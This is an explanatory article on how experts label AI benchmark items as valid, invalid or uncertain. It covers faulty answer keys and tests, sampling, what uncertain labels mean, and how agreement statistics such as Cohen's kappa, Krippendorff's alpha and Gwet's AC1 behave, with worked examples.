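# Valid, Invalid and Uncertain Labels for Benchmark Items: Reviewer Agreement and the Effect of Leaving Out Uncertain Cases

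## How experts review the items of a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Some items contain mistakes because people wrote them in a hurry, copied them from exam papers or scraped them from the history of software projects. Benchmark makers and outside critics therefore ask experts to review each item and label it, often as valid, invalid or uncertain. The analyst's treatment of the uncertain items affects both the resulting quality figure and the reported agreement between reviewers.

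An item consists of a question and a reference answer, or answer key, against which a program (less often a person) marks the model's response. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a well-known example, has 2,500 very hard questions across many academic subjects, and a model gets a question right if its final answer matches the reference answer. Coding benchmarks use a set of tests instead of a reference answer. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how this works for SWE-bench, whose items are real bug reports from open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, but never the tests. Its repair counts only if the code then passes both the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that check that the rest of the program still works.

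This kind of marking only checks whether an answer matches the reference answer, so a faulty item can raise or lower a model's score. For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has an item about four girls raising money for a carnival. The amounts they raise total $2,180, but the reference answer is $2,280. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the written solution adds $400 instead of one girl's $300. A model that adds correctly is therefore marked wrong, while one that makes the same mistake, or whose training data included the reference answer, is marked right.

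Something close to that last case has happened. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it.

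The distortion can be large. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on the corrected items rose from 14% to 52%. Some of that rise probably comes from how the team found the items, since one of the warning signs it used was disagreement between models' answers and the answer key.

### What can be wrong with an item

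*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) has a compact criterion for a correct item. The question must be answerable as written, and the reference answer must satisfy whatever the question asks for. In a multiple-choice item no other option may satisfy it too. Most of the faults that reviewers look for break one of those conditions, or else sit in the marking:

- The reference answer is wrong. A computer-security question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, asks which of four terms is not a classic security property. The key marks availability, but the odd one out is correctness.
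- The question is underspecified. An econometrics item in MMLU asks what would follow if one changed a detail of "question 21", and the model never sees question 21.
- Several answers are defensible. An MMLU item asks for the factors of 36 − 9x², and three of the four options multiply out to exactly that. Truong and colleagues count the item as invalid. A mathematics teacher might reply that "factor" conventionally means "factor completely", which leaves only the keyed option.
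- The tests reject correct solutions. One SWE-bench task has tests that import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. As OpenAI noted, many working solutions fail on that import. Simpler marking programs do the same thing on a smaller scale: one that Truong and colleagues examined accepted $7 and rejected $7.00.
- The tests accept wrong or incomplete solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an AI-assisted audit of 100 random tasks from a later coding benchmark, has the case of a website that should let people register without an email address. Both tests supply an email address anyway, so nothing checks the feature.

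The same audit found a task whose tests pass only if the code contains the bug. The original programmers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark makers copied the tests from before the bug was fixed.

Tests reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones often enough to matter. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports figures from the company Datacurve, which drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and had an AI judge check the solutions of ten model configurations. The tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

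Some faults in an item do not affect the score. Zhai and colleagues sort defects into 19 categories, ten of which concern the rationale, the worked solution that accompanies the reference answer. Standard marking does not use the rationale, so an item with a muddled rationale and a correct answer still works as a test question, though the muddle is a reason for a reviewer to check the answer again.

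### One review from start to finish

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) gives a fairly full account of a review of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then trained experienced software engineers on the benchmark's goals, the list of faults and the borderline cases, and assigned five of them to each flagged task.

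An engineer first formed a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution alone, then read the filter's analysis and the transcripts of models' attempts. A reviewer who reads the filter's diagnosis first may simply agree with it. This order is only a partial safeguard, because an engineer who knows that every task under review has already failed a check may still be readier to find fault. The engineer then recorded a label for the kind of fault and a severity rating, both based on concrete evidence. Disagreements and low-confidence cases went to further review.

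The engineers identified 249 of the 286 tasks as broken. In a parallel review of the same tasks, AI agents investigated each one and a researcher, who made the final decisions, identified 200 as broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the parallel review.

OpenAI gave no figure for the time per task. Phan and colleagues set three to five minutes per question for reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, and let them choose an "Unsure" score. That is enough time to spot a question that makes no sense, but hardly enough to rework a research-level derivation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports this finding by the research organisation FutureHouse and also mentions the short reviews.

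### The three labels

A reviewer labels an item valid after judging that the question can be answered as written and that the reference answer is right. A reviewer labels it invalid after finding a fault serious enough to make scores on the item unreliable. Reviewers who commit to neither label mark the item uncertain, and their reasons for doing so can be very different. A decided item is one labeled valid or invalid.

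Zhai and colleagues applied these three labels separately to the question, the answer and the rationale of items in Humanity's Last Exam. After two stages of checking and repair, 689 of the 2,500 items were still uncertain.

Many schemes use other words for the labels, and some have no third label. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench, for which it had asked developers to rate problems with each task from 0 to 3. A rating of 0 or 1 meant that the task could stay, a 2 or 3 meant that it should go, and developers who were unsure still had to pick a number. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) used "arguable" as a third label. Three engineers rated 58 of an automatic grader's verdicts on models' solutions and called 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong.

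Competent reviewers could label one question from Humanity's Last Exam valid, invalid or uncertain. Metacelsus quoted it as an example of a "gotcha" in the online discussion thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer is oganesson. Nobody has found oganesson, element 118, in nature. Physicists at Dubna in Russia first made it in 2002, an atom or so at a time, and its atoms last around a millisecond.

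Suppose three chemists review the item. The first labels it valid because oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as helium, neon and radon, the year in the question points to the Dubna experiment, and nothing in that column could be rarer. The second labels it invalid because calculations predict that oganesson would be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so it is neither noble nor a gas, and because the Earth contained none of it for almost all of 2002. He would have answered radon. The third sees that the answer depends on whether "noble gas" means a column of the table or a way of behaving, and on whether atoms that existed for a millisecond count as part of the Earth's matter that year. She labels the item uncertain because the question doesn't specify either.

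None of them has made a mistake in chemistry. The chemist who chose "uncertain" might well have chosen "invalid" under different instructions, since many reviewers treat an ambiguity that large as a fault in itself.

### Random samples and flagged items

The conclusions that labels can support depend on how the items were selected for review. If reviewers take a random sample, the share of faulty items in it estimates the share in the whole benchmark. *SALUS* (2026) reports such a review for BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. The team drew 200 of 1,534 tasks at random, checked that the sample matched the full set in difficulty and in the databases it covered, and found 68 faulty tasks, or 34.0%. With a sample this size, the true share could easily be six percentage points higher or lower.

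Even when items are chosen at random, someone must decide how strict the review should be. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers per task. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, removing any that at least one developer had flagged for a serious problem, and described the result as probably overzealous.

When reviewers examine only items that already look suspicious, the fault rate they find applies to those items, not to the whole benchmark. In 2026, OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because the company's o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. The reviewers found about 82 faulty tasks,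 which shows only that at least 16.4% of the 500 were flawed. The other 362 tasks are probably sounder than the 138, but the audit did not examine them.

Truong and colleagues flagged items systematically, using right-or-wrong marks from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. If models that do well on other items miss an item and weaker models get it right, the answer key may be wrong. To find such items, they used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates from these marks how closely the abilities behind two items are related. They averaged each item's correlations with the other items, and experts then inspected the 50 most anomalous items in each benchmark. The reviewers included a native Thai speaker for a set of Thai exams, two licensed medical professionals for three medical sets, and a psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment. For the mostly factual sets, the team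 checked items against public sources such as Wikipedia.

Their headline figure is a precision of 84% (42 of 50 items), the highest among the nine benchmarks. Precision here means the share of inspected items in which the reviewers confirmed a fault. It measures how well the flagging works, not how many of a benchmark's items are faulty. A benchmark of 1,000 items with only 42 faulty ones could produce the same 84% if the flagging ranked all 42 among the 50 inspected.

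The figure would also not hold if the experts kept going down the list. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a later study of statistically flagged items, found that precision drops after the highest-ranked ones. Much of the drop comes from items with no stable single best answer, such as those that depend on a convention. Because these debatable items rank below plain errors, reviewers who stop early will see fewer items that need an uncertain label.

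The method also assumes that a model's average score sums up its ability. In a benchmark that mixes very different skills, a sound item can correlate negatively with the rest and end up on the list. An item that every model fails produces no usable correlation, even if the item is badly flawed.

Truong and colleagues also tried an AI model, OpenAI's o1, as a first reviewer on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, with people checking its judgements. Its precision in identifying invalid items was 98%. About 30 of the 100 questions were invalid, whereas reviewers for an earlier revision of GSM8K had labelled only 88 of 997 invalid. Most of the gap arises because the earlier reviewers looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, while Truong and colleagues also counted marking errors of the $7.00 kind, which made up roughly 28 of the 30.

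## What an uncertain label can mean

An uncertain label can record at least four different situations. The item may have no determinate answer. It may have one that the reviewer lacks the knowledge or time to find. The reviewer may lean towards valid or invalid with little confidence. Or one reviewer may have chosen valid and another invalid, with neither uncertain, and whoever compiled the results wrote "uncertain" for the pair. An analyst who sees only the label can't tell which of these happened, but needs to know to choose the right statistic.

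### Four situations behind one label

The oganesson question has no determinate answer as long as "noble gas" has two possible senses. All three chemists knew the relevant chemistry, so a fourth wouldn't help. The question's writer could explain which sense she meant, but the benchmark makers would then have to add her explanation to the question for models to see. That works for ambiguity, where the writer had a meaning in mind but gave too little context for a reader to infer it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. The writer of a vague question may never have had a more precise meaning in mind, and competent people may dispute any definition she now supplies.

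A reviewer's lack of knowledge produces the same label in the data. Suppose a mathematician who works on differential equations has a few minutes to check a topology question and marks it uncertain. The question has one right answer, which a topologist could derive in an afternoon. More time or a computer calculation might also settle it. Sometimes the reviewer lacks evidence rather than skill. *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a method for spotting claims that a source text does not support, describes freelance annotators who checked claims against nine or ten articles. Some claims needed evidence from outside those articles, so more careful reading would not have settled them.

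A reviewer may choose "uncertain" while leaning toward valid or invalid with low confidence. Suppose a physicist reworks a problem and gets half the value in the answer key. She suspects that the key is wrong, but because she did the integral by hand, she puts the chance at only about 70%. The label "uncertain" doesn't record that estimate. A numerical check would probably let her choose valid or invalid, as would a second physicist who solved the problem without seeing her result.

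One way to keep such estimates comes from historical linguistics. *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (2021) describes annotators who grade how plausible each grammatical tag is, so that a record reads "A/3, B/2". But the record doesn't show whether the annotator thinks one tag is correct and can't tell which, or thinks the word is partly both.

In the remaining case, the reviewers are each confident but disagree. For example, an MMLU item asks for the factors of 36 − 9x². A mathematics teacher labels it valid because "factor" means "factor completely", a colleague labels it invalid because three options multiply out correctly, and the published file lists it as uncertain. To resolve the disagreement, someone has to review the individual labels and the reasons for them. When the *VeriTrail* researchers did this for claims their annotators had disagreed on, they found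 that some disagreements came from mistakes and others from reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. They kept the majority label for 81% of claims, and an author supplied the label for the rest.

### Telling the situations apart

Researchers have drawn these distinctions before. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) includes interview questions for people who run annotation projects, with separate questions about cases where the correct label seemed ambiguous, impossible (the annotator did not have enough information) or subjective. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) sorts conflicting answers to questions about photographs in a similar way. One person answered "not visible" and another "empty" when asked where the white wine bottle was, which the paper classifies as visual uncertainty. Someone answered "rain water" when asked how high the water was, which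 the paper classifies as an annotator's mistake.

Reviewers find it harder to classify their own doubts. The grammatical-change project found that expert annotators could not always tell a real structural ambiguity from a gap in their own knowledge. This is plausible, because someone who has failed to derive an answer often doesn't know whether a better mathematician would succeed.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) tried to address the problem by asking people to label the same items twice. If annotators disagree with one another but each repeats the same label later, they probably hold different views. If they also change their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or they weren't paying attention. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items from each of four language datasets twice, two weeks apart. The original annotators had disagreed on all of these items. People repeated their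 own label 74% of the time and matched another person's label 67% of the time.

Two postdoctoral researchers then classified items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. Their categories were not significantly related to the pattern of repeated labels. They also agreed little with each other, scoring between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study was small and used deliberately difficult items, but it gives little reason to think that anyone can work out afterwards what an uncertain label meant. Whoever runs a review should ask reviewers for their reason when they assign the label, and treat that reason as a clue.

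### Midpoint, category or missing value

How an analyst should count an "uncertain" label depends on the reason for it. The physicist leans towards invalid, so her label is a point between invalid and valid on an ordered scale, although recording her 70% would be better. The chemist finds the oganesson question ambiguous, which is a finding about the item, so that label belongs in a separate, unordered category, or with the invalid items if the instructions treat ambiguity as a fault. The mathematician who doesn't know topology has made no observation about the item, so his label is a missing value. When "uncertain" records a disagreement, the analyst should restore the original labels.

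These choices change how much two reviewers seem to disagree. The table shows their disagreement on one item, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Two reviewers' labels | Ordered scale | Separate category | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and invalid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valid and uncertain | 0.5 | 1 | No comparison |
| Uncertain and uncertain | 0 | 0 | No comparison |

The bottom row is the easiest to misread. Two reviewers who both label a question "uncertain" because they don't know topology haven't agreed about the question, unlike two chemists who both find a question ambiguous. Their matching labels still count as perfect agreement, whether "uncertain" is treated as a point on an ordered scale or as a separate category.

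Quality figures also depend on how uncertain labels are treated. If 100 items get 60 valid, 20 invalid and 20 uncertain labels, the average score is 70% on an ordered scale that puts uncertain halfway between invalid and valid. The valid share is 60% if uncertain is its own category, and 75% if the uncertain labels are discarded.

Published studies have used all three treatments. *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions, let annotators choose among five kinds of sensitive question, "non-sensitive" and "cannot decide", and its agreement figure treats all seven options as separate categories. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), a survey of safety professionals, gave respondents two ways to stay undecided. The researchers kept "neither agree nor disagree" as the midpoint of a five-point scale and discarded "do not know" along with blank answers, after comparisons persuaded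 them that this was safe. A benchmark team would need a similar check, because discarding uncertain items is harmless only if they resemble the items reviewers could judge. They may not, since a question that is hard to check was probably also hard to write correctly.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested two weights for "unsure" answers. They showed people images of handwritten digits and asked whether each image showed a 0, a 1 and so on up to 9. People could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. Suppose someone answers "yes" for 7, "unsure" for 1 and "no" for the rest. If "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", the image is labelled two-thirds a 7 and one-third a 1. If the two answers count equally, the split is even. Models trained on the two versions differed in accuracy by less than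 two percentage points, so the weight hardly mattered there. But both versions kept the annotators' doubts in some form, and each image had about six annotators, whereas a benchmark review with two reviewers per item has far fewer answers to average.

### Forced choice and response sets

Some reviews, such as OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench, don't allow an uncertain label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences of such a rule. It studies AI models that judge other models' outputs, and the human ratings that researchers use to check these judges. Human raters often find more than one rating reasonable. In forced-choice elicitation they must still pick one, while in response-set elicitation they give every rating they find reasonable. With the labels valid and invalid, response-set elicitation allows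 three responses: only valid, only invalid, or both.

The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks the recorded ratings of an item into three parts:

- Real differences of interpretation. The vector θ gives the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they worked carefully.
- Rater error. The matrix E gives the probability that a rater with one settled response set reports another, for instance because she overlooked an option.
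- Forced-choice effects. The matrix F gives the probability that a rater picks each single option from the set she has in mind.

The recorded shares are then o = F(Eθ). Suppose 100 reviewers judge one item. On careful reflection, 30 would find only "valid" reasonable, 30 only "invalid", and 40 both. Four of those 40 overlook the ambiguity and think only of "valid", so the counts become 34, 30 and 36. Under forced choice, the 36 who have both labels in mind must pick one. If three-quarters of them pick "invalid" because they would rather be strict, the recorded labels are 43 valid and 57 invalid.

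Another 100 reviewers could produce the same record without any of them seeing ambiguity, if 43 were convinced that the item is valid and 57 that it is invalid. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters never make errors, forced-choice ratings reveal which sets of answers raters find reasonable only when each possible set has its own option. They call such a task fully specified. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough, provided that raters must choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

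With that instruction, an uncertain label would mean only that valid and invalid are both reasonable labels. The mathematician who doesn't know topology would need a separate option. The model also assumes that all raters have the same error rates and forced-choice habits on a given item, but real reviewers surely differ in both.

To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated human raters and a range of AI judges. They selected judges by their agreement with the human ratings, then checked how often the selected judge would make the same decision as the human population about whether to allow or suppress an output. Judges selected with one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those selected with three ratings per item on an underspecified task.

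In the simulations, rater error did less harm to the selection of judges than forced choice did, even at an error rate of 30%. Rater error makes the human ratings a less accurate standard for all judges alike, whereas forced choice distorts both the human ratings and the judges' ratings, sometimes in opposite directions. But rater error had a significant effect on estimates of how common a property was, so it remains a concern for benchmark reviews, which usually aim to estimate how many items are faulty.

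They also tested five commercial models as judges of real online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters could answer "hard to say", but the available data merged that answer with "not toxic", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people in the merged group would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable label. If none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge and ranked first on the usual agreement measure. If 30% would, Sonnet still ranked first on that measure but matched human decisions on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. Raising the assumed share from zero to 5% doubled the estimated proportion of toxic comments.

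Nobody measured the true share among the human raters, but the researchers made a rough estimate from the judge models' ratings. The estimates were 32% and 44% for the two models closest to the human ratings, and 11% or less for the other three. The 30% scenario is therefore plausible but unproven. Merging "uncertain" with a decided label leaves later analysts to make similar guesses.

The published version has broader evidence, from 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. This maximum comes from selecting AI judges, so it doesn't predict how large the effect would be in a review of benchmark items, although forced choice loses information there too.

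### Whether to offer the label

Survey researchers have argued for years about whether to offer a "don't know" option, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, describe the dispute for people who collect data for AI. Supporters say that having no opinion is a legitimate answer and that forcing people to answer produces worse data. Opponents say the option encourages satisficing, which means taking shortcuts instead of thinking a question through.

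Opponents of offering a no-opinion option have substantial evidence. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) reports nine experiments from three household surveys. The respondents most likely to choose the option were the least educated, those who put little effort into the survey, and those who answered secretly instead of aloud. People also chose it more often later in the survey. Leaving it out did not make the answers worse, judging by how consistent they were over time and how they changed when the question was deliberately altered.

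Part of this applies to benchmark reviews. Expert reviewers are well educated, but they usually work alone at a screen and are probably tired by the eightieth item. The result about quality applies less well, because those surveys measured attitudes, which have no answer key. A reviewer who has to guess about a topology question may make the same wrong guess twice, and in a consistency check that would count in favour of forcing her to answer.

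Studies of labelling are more favourable to offering a "don't know" option. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, half of the labellers could choose "don't know". Fewer than 3% did, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Eckman and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that the option doesn't encourage shortcuts. The result does suggest that those labellers didn't abuse the option, but so few chose it that it could hardly have changed the distribution. Benchmark reviews can produce far more uncertainty, as Zhai and colleagues' review of Humanity's Last Exam did. Pavlovic and colleagues also state that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage shortcuts, but they cite Eckman and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

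They do add evidence that the label carries information. They trained some models only on the majority's choice of digit, which left out the annotators' doubts. These models were still less confident about images that more people had been unsure about, with rank correlations between −0.34 and −0.47 on real handwriting. *VeriTrail* likewise found lower agreement on claims where annotators had expressed uncertainty. However, these results don't rule out that some reviewers choose "uncertain" to save effort. Doing so saves the most effort on difficult items, so lazy uncertain labels would collect on the same items as honest ones.

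The opponents also complain that people use the uncertain label at different rates. Suppose two reviewers both think an item is 80% likely to be valid. If one labels items uncertain when she is less than 95% sure and the other does so only below 60%, they will record a disagreement although they believe the same thing. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such differences in threshold. Forensic scientists also have difficulty telling whether an uncertain result comes from a poor specimen or a cautious examiner.

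Frequent use of the label also does not reliably identify the weaker reviewers. The household surveys found that less educated people chose "no opinion" more often. But *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which reviews research on annotators, reports that although people usually judge their own confidence well, unskilled annotators overrate themselves. Those annotators would presumably use the label too little.

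On balance, the case for offering the "uncertain" label is stronger, at least for expert reviews. When reviewers are forced to guess, later analysis can't recover their doubt, but a review team can check whether reviewers are using the label to avoid effort. Eckman and colleagues suggest recording the time spent on each screen and sending reminders to people who often choose "don't know". None of these studies involved experts checking benchmark items, so we don't know how much effort such reviewers would avoid.

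The wording of the form also affects the answers. Response-set elicitation asks people to select every label that applies, but eye-tracking studies show that respondents to such questions don't read all the options. Separate yes-or-no questions work better. When researchers asked about hate speech and offensive language on two screens instead of one, labellers flagged more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better. A benchmark team could therefore ask whether "valid" is a reasonable label, then whether "invalid" is, and then whether the reviewer had the knowledge and time to judge. Some people tend to answer yes to any yes-or-no question, which would make items look more ambiguous than they are. Including a few plainly sound items would show how often that happens.

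## Measuring agreement when there are three labels

When two reviewers have labelled the same items, the benchmark team usually reports how well the reviewers agree. If another competent reviewer would have labelled the items differently, the share labelled valid depends partly on who did the reviewing. In *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, Gwet (2021) similarly says of ratings in general that high agreement lets a researcher use the labels without asking who assigned them. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, since two reviewers can make the same mistake.

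The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the reviewers gave the same label. Suppose two reviewers label 100 items as follows.

| | Reviewer 2: valid | Reviewer 2: invalid | Reviewer 2: uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: valid | 60 | 3 | 7 | 70 |
| Reviewer 1: invalid | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Reviewer 1: uncertain | 7 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 70 | 12 | 18 | 100 |

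The reviewers agree on 60 + 7 + 9 = 76 items, so raw agreement is 76%. Of the 24 disagreements, six are between valid and invalid, and the other 18 involve an uncertain label.

The trouble with raw agreement is that two people who never read the items would also agree quite often if both labelled most of them valid. Chance-corrected coefficients try to allow for this. The ones below can all be written in the same form:

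coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate C.

### Kappa and its relatives

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, compares two reviewers. Its chance term assumes that each reviewer keeps using the labels at the same rates as before, but assigns them without regard to the items. In the table, both reviewers label 70% of items valid, 12% invalid and 18% uncertain, so the chance of a match is:

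- both valid: 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.4900
- both invalid: 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144
- both uncertain: 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324

These add up to C = 0.5368. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.5368) / (1 − 0.5368) = 0.2232 / 0.4632, or 0.48. The reviewers achieved a little under half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Scott's pi is almost the same as Cohen's kappa, except that it pools the two reviewers' labels before working out how often each label is used. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Cohen's formula allows the reviewers to have different rates, while Scott's assumes that their rates are the same. Pi is also 0.48 here because each reviewer used each label as often as the other did.

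Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when one reviewer is stricter than the other. Suppose there are only two labels, valid and invalid. One reviewer labels 85 of 100 items valid, the other labels 60 valid, and they agree on 65. Cohen's chance term is 0.57, which gives a kappa of 0.19, and Scott's is 0.60, which gives a pi of 0.12. Kappa is higher because its chance term allows for the difference in strictness. Reviewers with different thresholds for choosing "uncertain" will produce a similar gap.

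Fleiss' kappa extends pi to three or more reviewers. For each item, it takes the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If m reviewers label an item, and v of them choose valid, i invalid and u uncertain, that share is

[v(v − 1) + i(i − 1) + u(u − 1)] / [m(m − 1)]

With three reviewers, an item scores 1 if all agree, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if all three choose different labels. A is the average score over all items. C is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given.

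Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement differ. Of the 200 labels in the table, 140 are valid, 24 are invalid and 36 are uncertain. Two draws match with probability (140 × 139 + 24 × 23 + 36 × 35) / (200 × 199) = 0.534, so they differ with probability 0.466. The observed disagreement is 0.24, so alpha is 1 − 0.24 / 0.466 = 0.48.

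When two annotators label every item, alpha equals Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size, because it pools their labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language data, describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case, which isn't quite right. In the example with the stricter reviewer, alpha is 0.13, close to pi and well below kappa.

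Alpha's practical advantage is that it handles missing labels and different kinds of scale. An analyst can therefore treat "uncertain" as missing, but then only 73 of the 100 items have two decided labels to compare.

### Partial credit for near agreement

All the calculations so far treat "uncertain" as a separate category. If the labels are instead ordered, with "uncertain" between "valid" and "invalid", then two reviewers who choose "valid" and "uncertain" should get partial credit for agreement. In Gwet's medical example, two doctors who rate a multiple sclerosis diagnosis "certain" and "probable" do not fully agree, but they are closer to agreement than two who rate it "certain" and "doubtful".

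Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight. With linear weights and "uncertain" in the middle, valid against invalid counts as 1 and any disagreement involving "uncertain" counts as 0.5. The observed disagreement in the table is then:

(6 × 1 + 14 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.15

The expected disagreement uses the same weights and the reviewers' label rates. By chance, the two reviewers' labels would be valid and invalid on 16.8% of items, valid and uncertain on 25.2%, and invalid and uncertain on 4.3%. With the weights applied, the expected disagreement is 0.168 + 0.126 + 0.022 = 0.316. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.15 / 0.316 = 0.52.

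The coefficient rises only a little from 0.48, even though three-quarters of the disagreements now count half as much, because the weights also reduce the disagreement expected by chance, from 0.463 to 0.316. It rises at all because the observed disagreement falls by a slightly larger proportion.

Quadratic weights, the other common choice, count each disagreement involving "uncertain" as 0.25 and give an agreement of 0.57. The analyst chooses the weights, and the labels can't show whether "uncertain" lies halfway between the other two.

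### Gwet's AC1

AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that reviewers guess on only some items, and that a guess among K labels matches another label 1/K of the time. Nobody can observe which labels were guesses, so the formula estimates their share from how evenly the reviewers used the K labels. If they used them all equally often, every item counts as a possible guess, and if they labeled nearly every item "valid", the estimated share of guesses is very small.

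In symbols, with p for each label's share of all labels:

C = [sum of p(1 − p) over the labels] / (K − 1)

For the table, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.2100, 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056 and 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. These add up to 0.4632. With three labels, K − 1 is 2, so C = 0.4632 / 2 = 0.2316. AC1 is (0.76 − 0.2316) / (1 − 0.2316) = 0.5284 / 0.7684, or about 0.69.

An older coefficient, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, simply sets chance agreement at 1/K, as though reviewers chose each label equally often. The same 100 items therefore produce all of these values:

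| Measure | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.76 | None | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered labels | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| S | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Kappa and AC1 differ so much because kappa's chance term rises as one label becomes more dominant, while AC1's falls. In this table, two labels drawn at random match with probability 0.54 and differ with probability 0.46. Kappa uses 0.54 as its chance term, while AC1 uses half of 0.46, or 0.23. If the reviewers had used the three labels equally often, both chance terms would have been one third and both coefficients 0.64.

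Xie (2013) notes that different agreement measures often lead to different conclusions about the same data. Kappa remains the usual choice. *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) suggests one reason is that popular statistics packages offered few alternatives.

### When nearly all items are valid

A good benchmark has few faulty items, so reviewers should label most items valid. Kappa can then be low even when reviewers rarely disagree. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and disagree on 10. The second row below uses those numbers, with valid and invalid in place of pass and fail. The other rows vary the labels, and in every row disagreements are equally common in both directions.

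| Both valid | Both invalid | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Undefined | 1.00 |

In the first row, chance agreement is 50%, so the reviewers can exceed it by at most 50 percentage points. Ten disagreements reduce that margin by a fifth. In the second row, chance agreement is 82%, so the margin is only 18 points, and ten disagreements reduce it by more than half. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

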